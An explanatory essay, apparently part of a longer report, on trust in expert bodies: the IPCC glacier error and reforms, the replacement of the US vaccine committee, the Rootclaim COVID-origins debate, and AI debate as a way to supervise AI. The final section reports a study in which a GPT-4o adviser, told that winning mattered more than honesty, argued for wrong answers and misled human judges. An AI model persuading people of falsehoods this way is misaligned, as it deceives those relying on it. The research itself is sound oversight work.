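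The date came from a 1999 *New Scientist* article by Fred Pearce, based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The environmental group WWF repeated the claim in a 2005 report, and the panel took it from that report. Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010) notes that WWF had not based its report on peer-reviewed research. Science 2.0's *Himalayan Hype* adds that the figures came from media accounts of what Hasnain had supposedly said, rather than from Hasnain himself.

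Review should have caught this, but nobody made sure that the authors acted on the warnings it produced. The InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, later found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the reviewers' comments on the passage. The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser, who worked on another volume of the same assessment, said he had warned colleagues before publication.

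Outsiders then traced the error over the winter of 2009–10. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post by climate scientists, credits John Nielsen-Gammon, a Texas climatologist, with describing the problem on a blog in December 2009. Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, helped trace the sources. In a letter to *Science*, Cogley and three colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999. *New Scientist* reported in January 2010 that the claim came from its own interview. A few days later, Vaughan (2010) reported in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* that the panel had begun a review.

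When an Indian government paper questioned in November 2009 whether the region's glaciers were retreating abnormally fast, the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January he said that the panel was looking into the 2035 claim, but that "the science doesn't change". The panel's leaders admitted the mistake on 20 January, within about a week of the *New Scientist* article but nearly three years after the panel released the report. *Himalayan glacier melt overstated* (Doyle, 2010) quotes their regret for "the poor application of well-established" procedures and notes that the flaw lay in one paragraph of a 938-page report.

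In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, jointly asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. Its report that August judged the panel's process successful overall but found weaknesses at almost every stage. It recommended that:

- review editors make sure that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments
- authors flag sources that have not been through peer review
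- authors give numerical probabilities only where the evidence is good enough, since the 2007 volume had expressed high confidence in some statements with little behind them
- the panel adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, limit its chair to one assessment and plan how to respond quickly to criticism
- an executive committee that included outsiders run the panel between sessions.

The panel finished its reforms in June 2012 and adopted most of this, though it filled the executive committee from its own leadership.

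As one of the reforms, the panel adopted a protocol for correcting errors in 2011. Anyone can report a suspected error. The panel's officers first decide whether it is a mistake that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New research and differences of interpretation don't count. If it may be a real error, the leaders of the working group consult the chapter's authors, and the panel posts any correction publicly and tells the person who reported it. The protocol covers every step from noticing an error to publicizing the correction, and it works partly because everybody reads the same fixed text. Its weakness is that the panel judges its own mistakes, with no outside body to appeal to.

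### Trust by party

When the glacier story broke, critics were already accusing climate scientists of manipulating data. In November 2009 someone had hacked the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and released thousands of emails, some of which critics read as evidence. A British inquiry led by Muir Russell concluded in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but that they had not been open enough.

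Americans were divided by party before either episode. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who said there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 49% in April 2008 to 35% in early October 2009, while the share of Democrats fell from 83% to 75%. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in December 2009, after the emails but before the glacier story, 58% of Republicans said they had little or no trust in what scientists say about the environment, twice the share in April 2007. The figure for Democrats had hardly changed.

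*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the emails reduced trust in scientists, mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. The Stanford researcher Jon Krosnick found a smaller effect in June 2010. Only 9% of Americans both knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 13% said the same about the reports of errors by the panel. The two results may be compatible, because a tenth of the public can be a much larger share of one party.

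The partisan gap in trust was still there years after the reforms. In *The Politics of Climate* (2016), Pew reported that 70% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change.

Bad procedure therefore seems to explain a little of the fall in trust and not much of the gap between the two sides. The emails and the glacier error were the same for everyone, but mainly one side lost trust, and it had begun to do so before they came out. If procedure had been the main cause, better procedure should have won some of these people back, and there is little sign that it did. A better explanation is what people expect the findings to be used for. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) gave volunteers the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures, but told some that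 the answer to climate change was government regulation and others that it was the free market. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the answer was regulation and 55% when it was the free market.

The procedure is still useful. Readers deciding whether to trust the panel can look up the comments, the grades and the corrections, so the procedure helps justify trust even where it fails to produce it. But it gives a say to governments, and the American dispute is between parties. Voters had little reason to feel represented by delegates from the other party's administration, whether Obama's or Trump's.

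### Consent without the United States

Since 2025, the United States has had no delegation at the panel for either party to distrust. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered the country to withdraw from the panel and 65 other bodies. However, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal, the panel has no formal exit procedure. Any UN member can take part, so a government leaves by ceasing to attend, nominate authors or pay. The United States had already stopped doing all three. It missed its first session in March 2025 and another that October, nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025. It was absent again in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major United Nations Report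 Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

American scientists are still involved in the panel's work. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions. Other organisations nominated them, and philanthropists have helped to fund them. The loss of US funding also hurts the panel, since the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in its history. But the loss of the US government's consent may have a longer effect. As things stand, the government will have no say on the wording of the next reports, and it can tell Americans that it never agreed to them.

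The panel has held up well in one respect, because no single government can replace its members. A government that dislikes its own expert committee can do so, as the US government did with its vaccine advisers in 2025. The United States could only withdraw from the panel, which continued its work.

The governments that stayed can do more harm, because the panel works by consensus and a few of them can block a decision. Every earlier assessment had a timetable within two years of starting. The seventh began in July 2023 and still has none. Many countries want all three main volumes in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change that will guide the next national targets. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for a slower schedule, which they say developing countries need to take part properly. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff,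 the political scientist Kari De Pryck sees obstruction but also "legitimate comments on inclusivity and diversity". Whatever the motive, a report that arrives after the review will be of limited use in setting those targets.

In October 2026 the governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed a budget for 2027 at an online session in early December but put off the timetable until March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that they needed to agree the timetable by the end of 2026 for everything to be published in time for the UN review. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online session difficult. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the budget talks quotes a negotiator from Chad as saying that fewer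 than ten African countries managed to take part.

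## The US vaccine advisory committee after its members were replaced

Unlike the climate panel, the US government's vaccine committee answered to one official, the health secretary, who could replace all its members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), founded in 1964, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on which vaccines Americans should get and when. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years before becoming health secretary that February, dismissed all 17 members and chose new ones. A federal judge blocked 13 of his appointees in March 2026, and by early October the committee had not met again.

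### The committee before 2025

The health secretary appointed the members, mostly doctors and vaccine researchers, to overlapping four-year terms. Employees of vaccine makers could not serve. A researcher whose hospital ran a trial for a vaccine maker could serve, but had to declare the tie and abstain from votes on that company's vaccines.

Working groups reviewed the evidence before each vote. From 2010 they used GRADE, a standard method that rates the certainty of evidence from very low to high. Randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies at "low", and reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as small samples or conflicting results. The committee then applied a second framework, described in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), that covered benefits and harms as well as values, acceptability, cost, equity and feasibility.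 Members discussed all this in public and voted.

ACIP was therefore never purely a fact-finder. Kantrowitz would have objected that the same people judged the evidence and made the recommendations. But the framework listed the two kinds of judgment separately, so a critic could tell whether she disagreed with the estimate of a vaccine's harms or with the weight the committee gave them.

Formally, the committee only gave advice, which the CDC's director could reject. But once the CDC adopted a recommendation, most private insurers had to cover the vaccine at no charge. The committee also decided which vaccines to include in the federal Vaccines for Children programme, which serves about half of American children. Many states tied their own rules to the committee's advice.

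### The case for replacing the members

Kennedy wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he dismissed the members to restore public trust in vaccines, and his department called for a "clean sweep". He said that conflicts of interest plagued the committee, and that it had become a rubber stamp and had never recommended against a vaccine.

The last claim is wrong. In 1999 the committee withdrew its recommendation for a rotavirus vaccine after reports that it could cause a dangerous bowel blockage in infants, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that was working poorly. The complaint about conflicts of interest had more basis, but it was out of date. Congressional investigators found in 2000 that four of the eight members who had voted on that rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. Kanter and colleagues (2025) reported in *JAMA* that the share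 of members reporting a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a better argument for change. In August 2021 the Biden administration announced booster shots for all adults before the committee had reviewed the evidence. In October 2022 the committee unanimously put COVID-19 vaccines on the routine childhood schedule, although Denmark had by then stopped offering them to most children. Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, admitted that year that the agency's performance "did not reliably meet expectations". Republicans also lost trust in the agency. In Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026), the president of KFF, a health research organisation, recalls that it found 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC in early 2020. By September 2023 only about 40% trusted it on vaccines.

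It's much less clear that the committee was to blame. The best-known mistakes, on masks, testing and the early promise of boosters, came from the agency or the White House. Critics had a good case against the committee itself on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children. The committee was slow to correct itself, but it had begun to do so before its members were replaced. Its working group was already leaning towards narrower advice in April 2025.

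Kennedy's department gave as a second reason that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, so President Trump's administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. This is a fair complaint about who appoints a public body, but it has nothing to do with how well the members assessed evidence. Overlapping terms exist to prevent this kind of quick change of control.

### What the new committee did

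Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that Kennedy's appointees included critics of COVID-19 vaccine policy and people who did not specialise in vaccines. The committee soon reversed earlier advice. In September 2025 it recommended against giving children under four a combined shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Lee's *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (2025). This was a modest change with evidence behind it, since the combined shot causes slightly more fever-related seizures in toddlers and the old committee had already preferred separate shots for the first dose. The new committee also made COVID-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice. In December it stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the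 mother tests negative.

The largest change seems not to have gone through the committee. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases targeted by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Techdirt, a technology blog very hostile to Kennedy, saw no sign that even his appointees on the committee had requested the cut.

The CDC had also changed what it told the public about autism. Its website used to say that vaccines do not cause autism, a conclusion based on many large studies. In November 2025, on Kennedy's instructions, the agency rewrote the page to say that this claim was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. No new study prompted the change. The new text relied on a different standard of proof, which no vaccine could meet, because studies can show that any effect must be very small but can't rule it out entirely.

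### The court case

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy blocked the 13 appointments and the January cut to the vaccine schedule, and set aside the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy. The administration appealed only the decision on the appointments.

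At a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that the committee could not work because the court might also block any new members. The medical groups had earlier accused the health department of stalling its own appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. But the order may not survive. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained what legal authority allowed him to block the appointees. The law professor Jonathan Turley had already attacked the ruling in *Murphy's Law* (2026), noting that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy in immigration cases, though those rebukes are weak evidence about whether he was right in this one.

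Meanwhile the government has kept changing vaccine policy by other means. A new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and emphasised alternatives to them. In August Trump signed an executive order calling for children to get their shots at separate visits. The health department is taking nominations for new committee members until 31 December 2026. While the committee was idle, regulators approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's vaccine advice was at a standstill, Stobbe reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*.

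This looks like capture. Kennedy had a long public commitment to one side of the question, chose members sympathetic to it, and personally had the autism page rewritten. The January cut is the strongest evidence, because a government that wanted better advice would have waited for its own advisers to give it. Kennedy's defenders can say that an elected president's health secretary has every right to choose his advisers, and that a politician appointed the old members too. Both points are true, and they would be a good defence if Kennedy had appointed qualified people with different views and let them work through the evidence. The old committee's careful method offered no protection, since the person who appointed its members could also remove them.

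### Does trust follow control?

Two series of polls help show whether people judged the CDC by its methods, in which case their trust should have changed when the methods did, or by who was in charge, in which case it should have changed with the presidency. Both series are about the CDC rather than ACIP, because few people have an opinion of ACIP.

KFF asks how much people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". NewsNation's *Fewer than half of Americans trust FDA, CDC to do their job* reports KFF's survey of 1,380 adults from 8 to 15 April 2025, and KFF (2026) reports its survey of 1,426 adults from 13 to 20 January 2026. The other series asks about trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) surveyed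 2,205 adults from 19 March to 1 April 2026.

| Trust in the CDC | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | September 2023 | 88% | about 40% |
| Vaccine information | April 2025 | 70% | 51% |
| Vaccine information | January 2026 | 55% | 43% |
| Health recommendations | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% |
| Health recommendations | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% |

The change between the first two rows is the best evidence that who is in control affects trust. Democrats' trust fell by 18 points and Republicans' rose by about ten while the old committee was still using the same method. Kennedy had already taken over the health department by April 2025, so some Democrats may have been reacting to what he did there. But Republicans' trust could hardly have risen because the committee's work had improved.

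Party control of the CDC doesn't explain everything. Republicans' trust in the agency on vaccines then fell by eight points under their own president, although part of the drop may be chance, since KFF's margin of error for each party was six points in January. In the de Beaumont Foundation's series, trust fell from 77% to 47% among independents, who should have little reason to favor either party's control. Party control is even harder to reconcile with 2020, when Republicans' trust in the CDC dropped from 90% to about 60% between the spring and September under Trump. He was publicly contradicting the agency, so Republicans may have been responding to what he said about it rather than to who formally controlled it.

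The two series also differ on which party trusts the CDC more. Their questions are worded differently and asked in a different order. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs a public policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that the Harvard poll asked about the CDC after two openly political questions, which probably made the answers more partisan (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*), so the fall to 34% among Democrats may be exaggerated. KFF (2026) found that by July similar shares of each party trusted the CDC for health information.

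The claim that trust follows control more closely than method fits the gap between the parties before June 2025 fairly well. After that, method and control changed together, and the polls don't show which one people were reacting to. A Democrat who stopped trusting the CDC because it had rewritten the autism page without new evidence was responding to its reliability, as warranted trust requires. Another who stopped on the day Kennedy was sworn in may have been responding to his party, but a survey would record the same answer for both.

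Kennedy predicted that the January cut would "rebuild trust in public health", and by that standard the changes have failed so far. KFF found that among people who had heard about the cut, 53% trusted federal health agencies less as a result and 14% trusted them more. Even among supporters of his Make America Healthy Again movement, about as many trusted the agencies less (27%) as more (28%).

People's beliefs about vaccines hardly moved. KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults in May whether it was true that measles, mumps and rubella vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Of these, 26% said it was definitely or probably true, compared with 24% in June 2023. Americans changed their opinion of the CDC far more than their beliefs about what it was telling them. This is a reason to doubt that a new fact-finder, human or AI, would settle a dispute by announcing an answer.

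### Rival advice

Other bodies began issuing vaccine advice to replace the committee's. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood schedule and still recommends hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states did much the same. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, reviews the evidence and publishes its search protocols so that others can check its conclusions. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reported that some pediatricians now write their own guidance because they feel they can no longer send families to the CDC.

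In a March 2026 poll by Jamieson's centre, about three-quarters of Americans or more trusted the main medical associations, while around six in ten trusted the CDC. But Kennedy has attacked the Academy for taking money from vaccine makers, and it is reasonable to want that funding disclosed. The state alliances consist entirely or mostly of states run by one party, and a conservative in Texas has no more reason to feel represented by them than a liberal in Oregon has to feel represented by Kennedy. Neither the associations nor the alliances can make a federal programme pay for a vaccine. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference that the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee and called their work a "Band-Aid".

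The split has also made it hard to find out the official advice. In August 2026, five months after Murphy blocked the cut to the schedule, Roll Call still reported that the number of routinely recommended vaccines had been reduced to 11. A parent looking up the advice would have had to know about both the schedule and the court order. Insurers pledged in September 2025 to keep covering the vaccines on the earlier list, but only through the end of 2026.

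Some of these parents will ask a chatbot. The share of adults who use one for health information at least weekly rose from 13% in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, according to KFF. Repeating the CDC had been an easy rule for chatbots, but a chatbot that followed it would have changed its answer on autism in November 2025, when the science had not changed. A chatbot that switched to repeating the Academy would have been right about autism, but many Republicans would have thought it was choosing the other side's experts. It could defend that choice by showing them the studies, which the CDC did not do when it changed its page.

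## The COVID-19 origins debate and experiments with AI debaters

The vaccine committee lost the trust of many Americans after one side of the dispute took over the appointments. By contrast, in a 2024 debate over the origin of COVID-19, the two opponents chose the judges together, agreed on the rules beforehand and staked $100,000 each on the verdict. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Peter Miller, a little-known programmer, argued that it had come from animals on sale at a market there. Both judges decided for Miller, but Wilf still believed that the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

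### How the two sides set it up

Wilf founded Rootclaim, which publishes numerical estimates on disputed questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. If events would not settle a question, judges acceptable to both sides would decide it. Miller accepted in the comments of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander published a long account of the debate in March 2024, but he was also involved in the bet, holding the stakes for a $1,000 fee.

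The contestants advertised for judges among the blog's readers. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges voted separately, and each vote decided half the stake. Each judge could also declare a draw.

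The debate took about 15 hours over three video sessions, which covered the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each session the sides presented their arguments and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf on genetics.

Alexander thinks the debate worked because the judges were capable scientists who had not made up their minds, and that such judges can be found only for some topics. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, anyone still undecided would be too unusual to trust as a judge. He suspects that even COVID-19 vaccines would be a difficult subject. If so, the method may be hard to use on the most polarised disputes.

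### The evidence

Miller's best evidence was the location of the first known cases. The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan seafood market, and about half of the next 40 had a link to it. Positive samples clustered in the corner where stalls sold wildlife. A virologist had photographed raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses, at a stall there in 2014.

Wilf replied that the market had only amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. He said that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, that half of the early patients had no known link to it, and that doctors may have missed other patients without a link because they were looking for market cases. Miller answered that officials started looking for market links only on 30 December, after the early cases had appeared. He also argued that the virus could not have circulated unnoticed for long. Cases doubled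 about every three and a half days, so an outbreak that had started a month earlier would have been roughly 256 times as large.

Deigin's best evidence was a 2018 grant proposal. In it, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American partners asked for money to collect bat coronaviruses and add a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps a virus infect human airway cells. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, but none of its roughly 1,500 known relatives in the same subgroup does. The site comes from 12 genetic letters that are missing from the closest known bat virus.

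Miller pointed out that the funder had rejected the proposal, and that the proposal gave the engineering work to the University of North Carolina. The Wuhan institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point, and the site was an awkward kind that no engineer was known to have used. Deigin thought the institute might have had unpublished samples, as most laboratories do.

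They also argued about two early strains of the virus. Miller said each had jumped from animals separately, relying partly on a 2022 paper in *Science* by Jonathan Pekar and 28 co-authors. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* describes a basic error in that paper. Once Weissman corrected it, the paper's data and model favoured one jump over two. The error doesn't seem to undermine the verdict, because both judges gave the two strains no weight in their calculations. But neither the debaters nor the judges caught it in 15 hours of cross-examination.

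### The verdict

Stansifer wrote 30,000 words explaining his decision and van Treuren 10,000. Both calculated the odds, but neither based his decision on the result. In the passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was appropriate, and said he attempted one only because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reasoned through the case informally, did the calculation separately and was relieved when the answers matched. He thought methods like Rootclaim's "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

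Van Treuren also let the advocates limit what he considered. He set the yearly risk of a leak from the institute at 5%, although he thought 1% was more realistic, because Wilf had argued for a high figure and Miller had offered little evidence against it. This is fair to two people with money at stake, but a public fact-finder that did the same would report a figure that was not its best estimate.

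Wilf said that he respected the judges but that they were wrong. He asked them to correct what he saw as mistakes in their written statements, which delayed the announcement. Rootclaim raised its own estimate of the probability of a laboratory leak. Wilf also blamed the format. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for every objection, so Wilf proposed that future debates be written, with regular feedback from the judges.

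The debate changed some minds. Alexander moved from near 50–50 to 90% for an animal origin. On a prediction market about who would win, the odds went from 70–30 for Wilf to a clear lead for Miller as the videos came out. But a larger market on the origin itself moved only from about 70% to 60% for a lab leak. Its traders may not have watched the debate, or they may have thought Miller was the better debater but still wrong.

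### How the parties calculated their odds

Rootclaim uses Bayesian reasoning, a standard way to update a belief as evidence comes in. One starts with prior odds, meaning the odds before looking at the specific clues. Each clue then multiplies the odds by a ratio called the Bayes factor:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the virus leaked ÷ chance of the clue if it came from animals)

The first known cases were at the market. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 Wuhan residents was a vendor there, so an outbreak from a laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing among them. If the virus came from animals, he put the chance at 40%, because the market had 7 of the city's 17 wildlife shops. The ratio of these two probabilities favours an animal origin by 4,000 to 1.

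Wilf accepted the formula but disputed its inputs. In his reply to Alexander, he said it was overconfident to put the chance of a lab leak's first cluster appearing at a busy market below 1%, since later outbreaks in China had also started at seafood markets. If the virus came from animals, he put the chance of a first cluster at a market below 3%, because the first SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. With those figures, the market cluster favours an animal origin by at most 3 to 1.

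Astral Codex Ten put everyone's estimates in the same format. The starting odds below assume that the institute was working on the virus, and later steps discount them for the possibility that it wasn't.

| Step | Wilf | Miller | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 80 to 1 for a leak | 4.4 to 1 for a leak | 128 to 1 for a leak | 165 to 1 for a leak |
| First known cases at the market | 2 to 1 for animals | 4,000 to 1 for animals | 2,000 to 1 for animals | 1,000 to 1 for animals |
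| New site from 12 extra letters | 20 to 1 for a leak | 5 to 1 for a leak | 20 to 1 for a leak | 25 to 1 for a leak |
| No suitable starting virus on the institute's lists | 2 to 1 for animals | 1,000 to 1 for animals | 2 to 1 for animals | 100 to 1 for animals |
| Final odds, with all other steps | 533 to 1 for a leak | about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for animals | 1,302 to 1 for animals | 285 to 1 for animals |

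Miller's total is absurd, and he seems to have meant it that way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander accepted that the extreme odds were "100% trolling" of Rootclaim's method. Even without Miller's odds, Wilf and Stansifer are a factor of almost 700,000 apart. The market alone accounts for a thousandfold difference, so most of their disagreement came down to one judgment about how special that market was. The method helped identify this disagreement but could not resolve it.

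### When clues are not independent

Multiplying Bayes factors works only if the clues are independent, meaning that once we assume a given explanation, one clue tells us nothing about the others. Suppose ten clues each favour a leak by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But if the ten clues are news reports of only two independent facts, and repeat reports of the same fact add nothing, they favour a leak by only 3², or 9 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then be 90% sure of a leak, but would be 99.998% sure if they treated all ten clues as independent.

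*Combatting bayesian criticism*, a legal article with a checklist for judges weighing evidence, lists this mistake as "dependence neglect". It is easy to make because ten clues look like more evidence than two, and each clue may be accurate.

Most clues overlap only partly. Miller gave a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer would choose such an odd cleavage site and a 1 in 20 chance that the engineer would add the unusual building block in front of it, which multiply to 1 in 200. Alexander objected that a scientist who does one strange thing is more likely to do another, perhaps to test strange sites. If half of the engineers who chose the odd site would also add the extra block, the combined chance is 1 in 20. The second number has to be the chance of the second clue *given the first*, and people rarely have data for that.

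Huge odds also deserve distrust because the argument behind them may be wrong. Wilf compared Miller's market figure to a prosecutor's claim that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA at a crime scene. Laboratories mix up samples far more often than that. If there is a 1% chance that Miller's reasoning about the market is mistaken, and the clue would then be equally likely under both explanations, his 4,000 to 1 shrinks to about 98 to 1.

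Wilf believed that he lost the debate because of this. Rootclaim had deliberately kept its numbers moderate to allow for such mistakes, while Miller had not. Wilf (2024) writes in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that the judges could not decide between the two sides, so they ended up with "some average of the two", which favoured whoever had exaggerated more.

The judges' numbers don't really fit this account. If they had split the difference between Wilf's and Miller's final odds by taking the geometric mean, they would have reached about a billion to one in favor of an animal origin. Their actual odds were 285 to 1 and 1,302 to 1. On the market clue, the same method would give about 90 to 1, but both judges were much closer to Miller. They seem to have found his argument better. Wilf's worry is still serious for AI judges, because a judge that averaged would reward exaggeration,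 and an advocate could test thousands of exaggerations on a copy of the judge before the hearing.

### The origins question in 2026

The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. In June 2025, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization called an animal origin "the best supported hypothesis" but not a conclusive one, according to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability*. The group found no scientific evidence that the virus was manipulated in a laboratory and then escaped.

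Others have moved toward the lab-leak hypothesis. Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, once thought the outbreak was almost certainly natural. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes him as saying he now thinks a leak is more likely because of information he has since seen. Rasmussen wrote *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* in response to news that the head of the US National Institutes of Health had invited Matt Ridley, an author known for promoting the leak hypothesis, to speak there.

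Bayesian analyses also still disagree. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, multiplied four factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. The 12 came from the pattern of cases among vendors at the market, though Miller's strongest evidence for an animal origin also came from the market. Levin calculated the last two factors assuming the outbreak was in Wuhan, so they don't count that coincidence again, but they could still overlap with each other. Weissman, whose own analysis favours a leak, accused Alexander of botching the Bayesian argument in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

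More analysis may not help much without more evidence, some of which governments hold. China denied that the market had a raccoon-dog stall and refused to release information about it. In the United States, according to Racket News, the campaign group US Right to Know has gone to court to obtain the Defense Intelligence Agency's records on the virus's origin. Soon after the Rootclaim debate, a records request turned up drafts of the 2018 grant proposal, in which the American partners told their Chinese colleagues that some of the laboratory tests could be done in Wuhan. Miller and his opponents disagreed about how much that mattered, but the judges had already voted, and the contest had no procedure for reopening a verdict.

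### Two AI systems and a judge

Few disputes can attract 200 hours of expert judging or a debater as skilled as Miller. In AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so neither side has a better memory or more time to prepare. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Like the cross-examination planned for the science court in 1976, it relies on opponents to expose each other's weak points. The hope is that keeping a false case consistent is harder than finding its flaws.

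In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people with opposed beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. Sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge first answered true or false and rated their confidence, then took part in three rounds of discussion and answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, argued for opposite answers and took the judge's questions. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. The models could cite both reliable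 sources and misinformation, but the judges could not look at the sources.

| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consulting the single adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. Debates improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so the difference came from the single adviser, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

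Mainstream judges were surprisingly easy to mislead. When they began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of all sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6% with two debaters.

Debate also made the judges' confidence slightly more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong, so lower is better. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after hearing one adviser.

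The way the researchers chose the debate judges may have made debate look more effective than it is. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better and more practised group. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, but they may have been better at questioning an AI.

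An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak competitor to debate. It was instructed that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Judges gave the correct final answer 84% of the time when their adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led them to the correct answer more often than debate did. Many chatbots would be right more often than that on claims like these. Debate is therefore most valuable when people can't tell whether a lone adviser is reliable or honest, for instance because an owner or a government may have influenced it.

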